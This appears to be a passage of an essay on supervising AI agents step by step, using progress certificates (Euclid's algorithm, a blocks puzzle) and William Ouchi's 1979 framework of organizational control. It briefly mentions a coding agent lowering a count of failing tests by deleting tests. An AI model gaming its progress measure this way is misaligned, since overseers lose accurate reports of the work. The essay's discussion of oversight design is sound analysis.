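Without reading on, a grader can check whether each line is valid and whether it makes progress. A line is valid if its arithmetic is right. Replacing 252 and 198 with 198 and 54 is safe because the two pairs have the same common divisors. A line makes progress if its remainder is smaller than the divisor. The remainders here are 54, 36, 18 and 0. Because they are whole numbers that shrink with each line, they must reach zero, so after the first line the grader knows that at most 54 more lines can follow. Far fewer are needed, because every remainder is less than half of the one two lines earlier.

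The line 252 = 0 × 198 + 252 is also true, but its remainder isn't smaller than 198, so it fails the progress check. A grader of ordinary algebra has to distinguish between truth and progress by intuition when a model writes 3n + 7 = 22.

A certificate of progress is a quantity that a grader can calculate from the prefix and the step. It must never fall below zero, must fall by at least a fixed amount with every approved step, and must equal zero only when the task is finished. Computer scientists have used such quantities since the 1960s to prove that programs stop.

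Choosing the right quantity takes care. Consider the puzzle with three blocks in which C starts on top of A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Counting how many of these two conditions are met favours the wrong first move, putting B on C. A better count is the number of blocks that aren't yet in their final place with everything beneath them also in place. Putting C on the table reduces this count from three to two, while putting B on C leaves it at three because C is still on A. Each move in the correct solution lowers the count by one, so a grader can approve each move on inspection.

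A coding agent replacing a program's date handling can report how many places still use the old code, and one migrating data can report how many records it has yet to copy and verify. Neither number shows that the project was a good idea. The number also measures progress only if the agent can't lower it without doing the work. An agent can reduce a count of failing tests by deleting tests, for example. For many choices of strategy, nobody knows a suitable quantity, because finding one would amount to knowing how to solve the problem.

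### What managers can supervise

Organisations faced the same choice long before AI. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), William Ouchi argued that a manager's ability to control work by watching how people do it depends on whether she knows how the work produces its result and whether she can measure that result.

| | She can measure the result | She can't measure it well |
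|---|---|---|
| She knows how the work produces the result | Supervise behaviour or measure results (the Apollo moon programme) | Supervise behaviour (a tin can factory) |
| She doesn't know | Measure results (a fashion boutique) | Rely on selection and shared values (a research laboratory) |

A foreman who knows how the machines make cans can tell from a worker's movements whether the cans will be sound. A boutique owner can't write down the steps that make a good buyer, but she can count sales. Neither approach works well in a research laboratory, so the laboratory uses what Ouchi calls clan control, hiring people who already care about good research and reinforcing those values.

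Ouchi's condition for supervising behaviour is close to the condition for approving a step in advance, since both require the supervisor to know how actions lead to results. It doesn't cover steps that a grader can approve without that knowledge, such as a line of algebra. Ouchi also classifies whole jobs, whereas the steps of one AI task can fall into different cells of his table. A support agent's eligibility check fits his tin-can example, while its choice of what to offer an angry customer is closer to the boutique.

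A literature search or a choice of research direction often resembles the work in Ouchi's laboratory, which can rely on people whose values it has reason to trust. But a developer who uses step-level supervision because she doesn't yet trust a model's values can't rely on them, so she has to enlarge the step, find a certificate, or keep the decision with a person.
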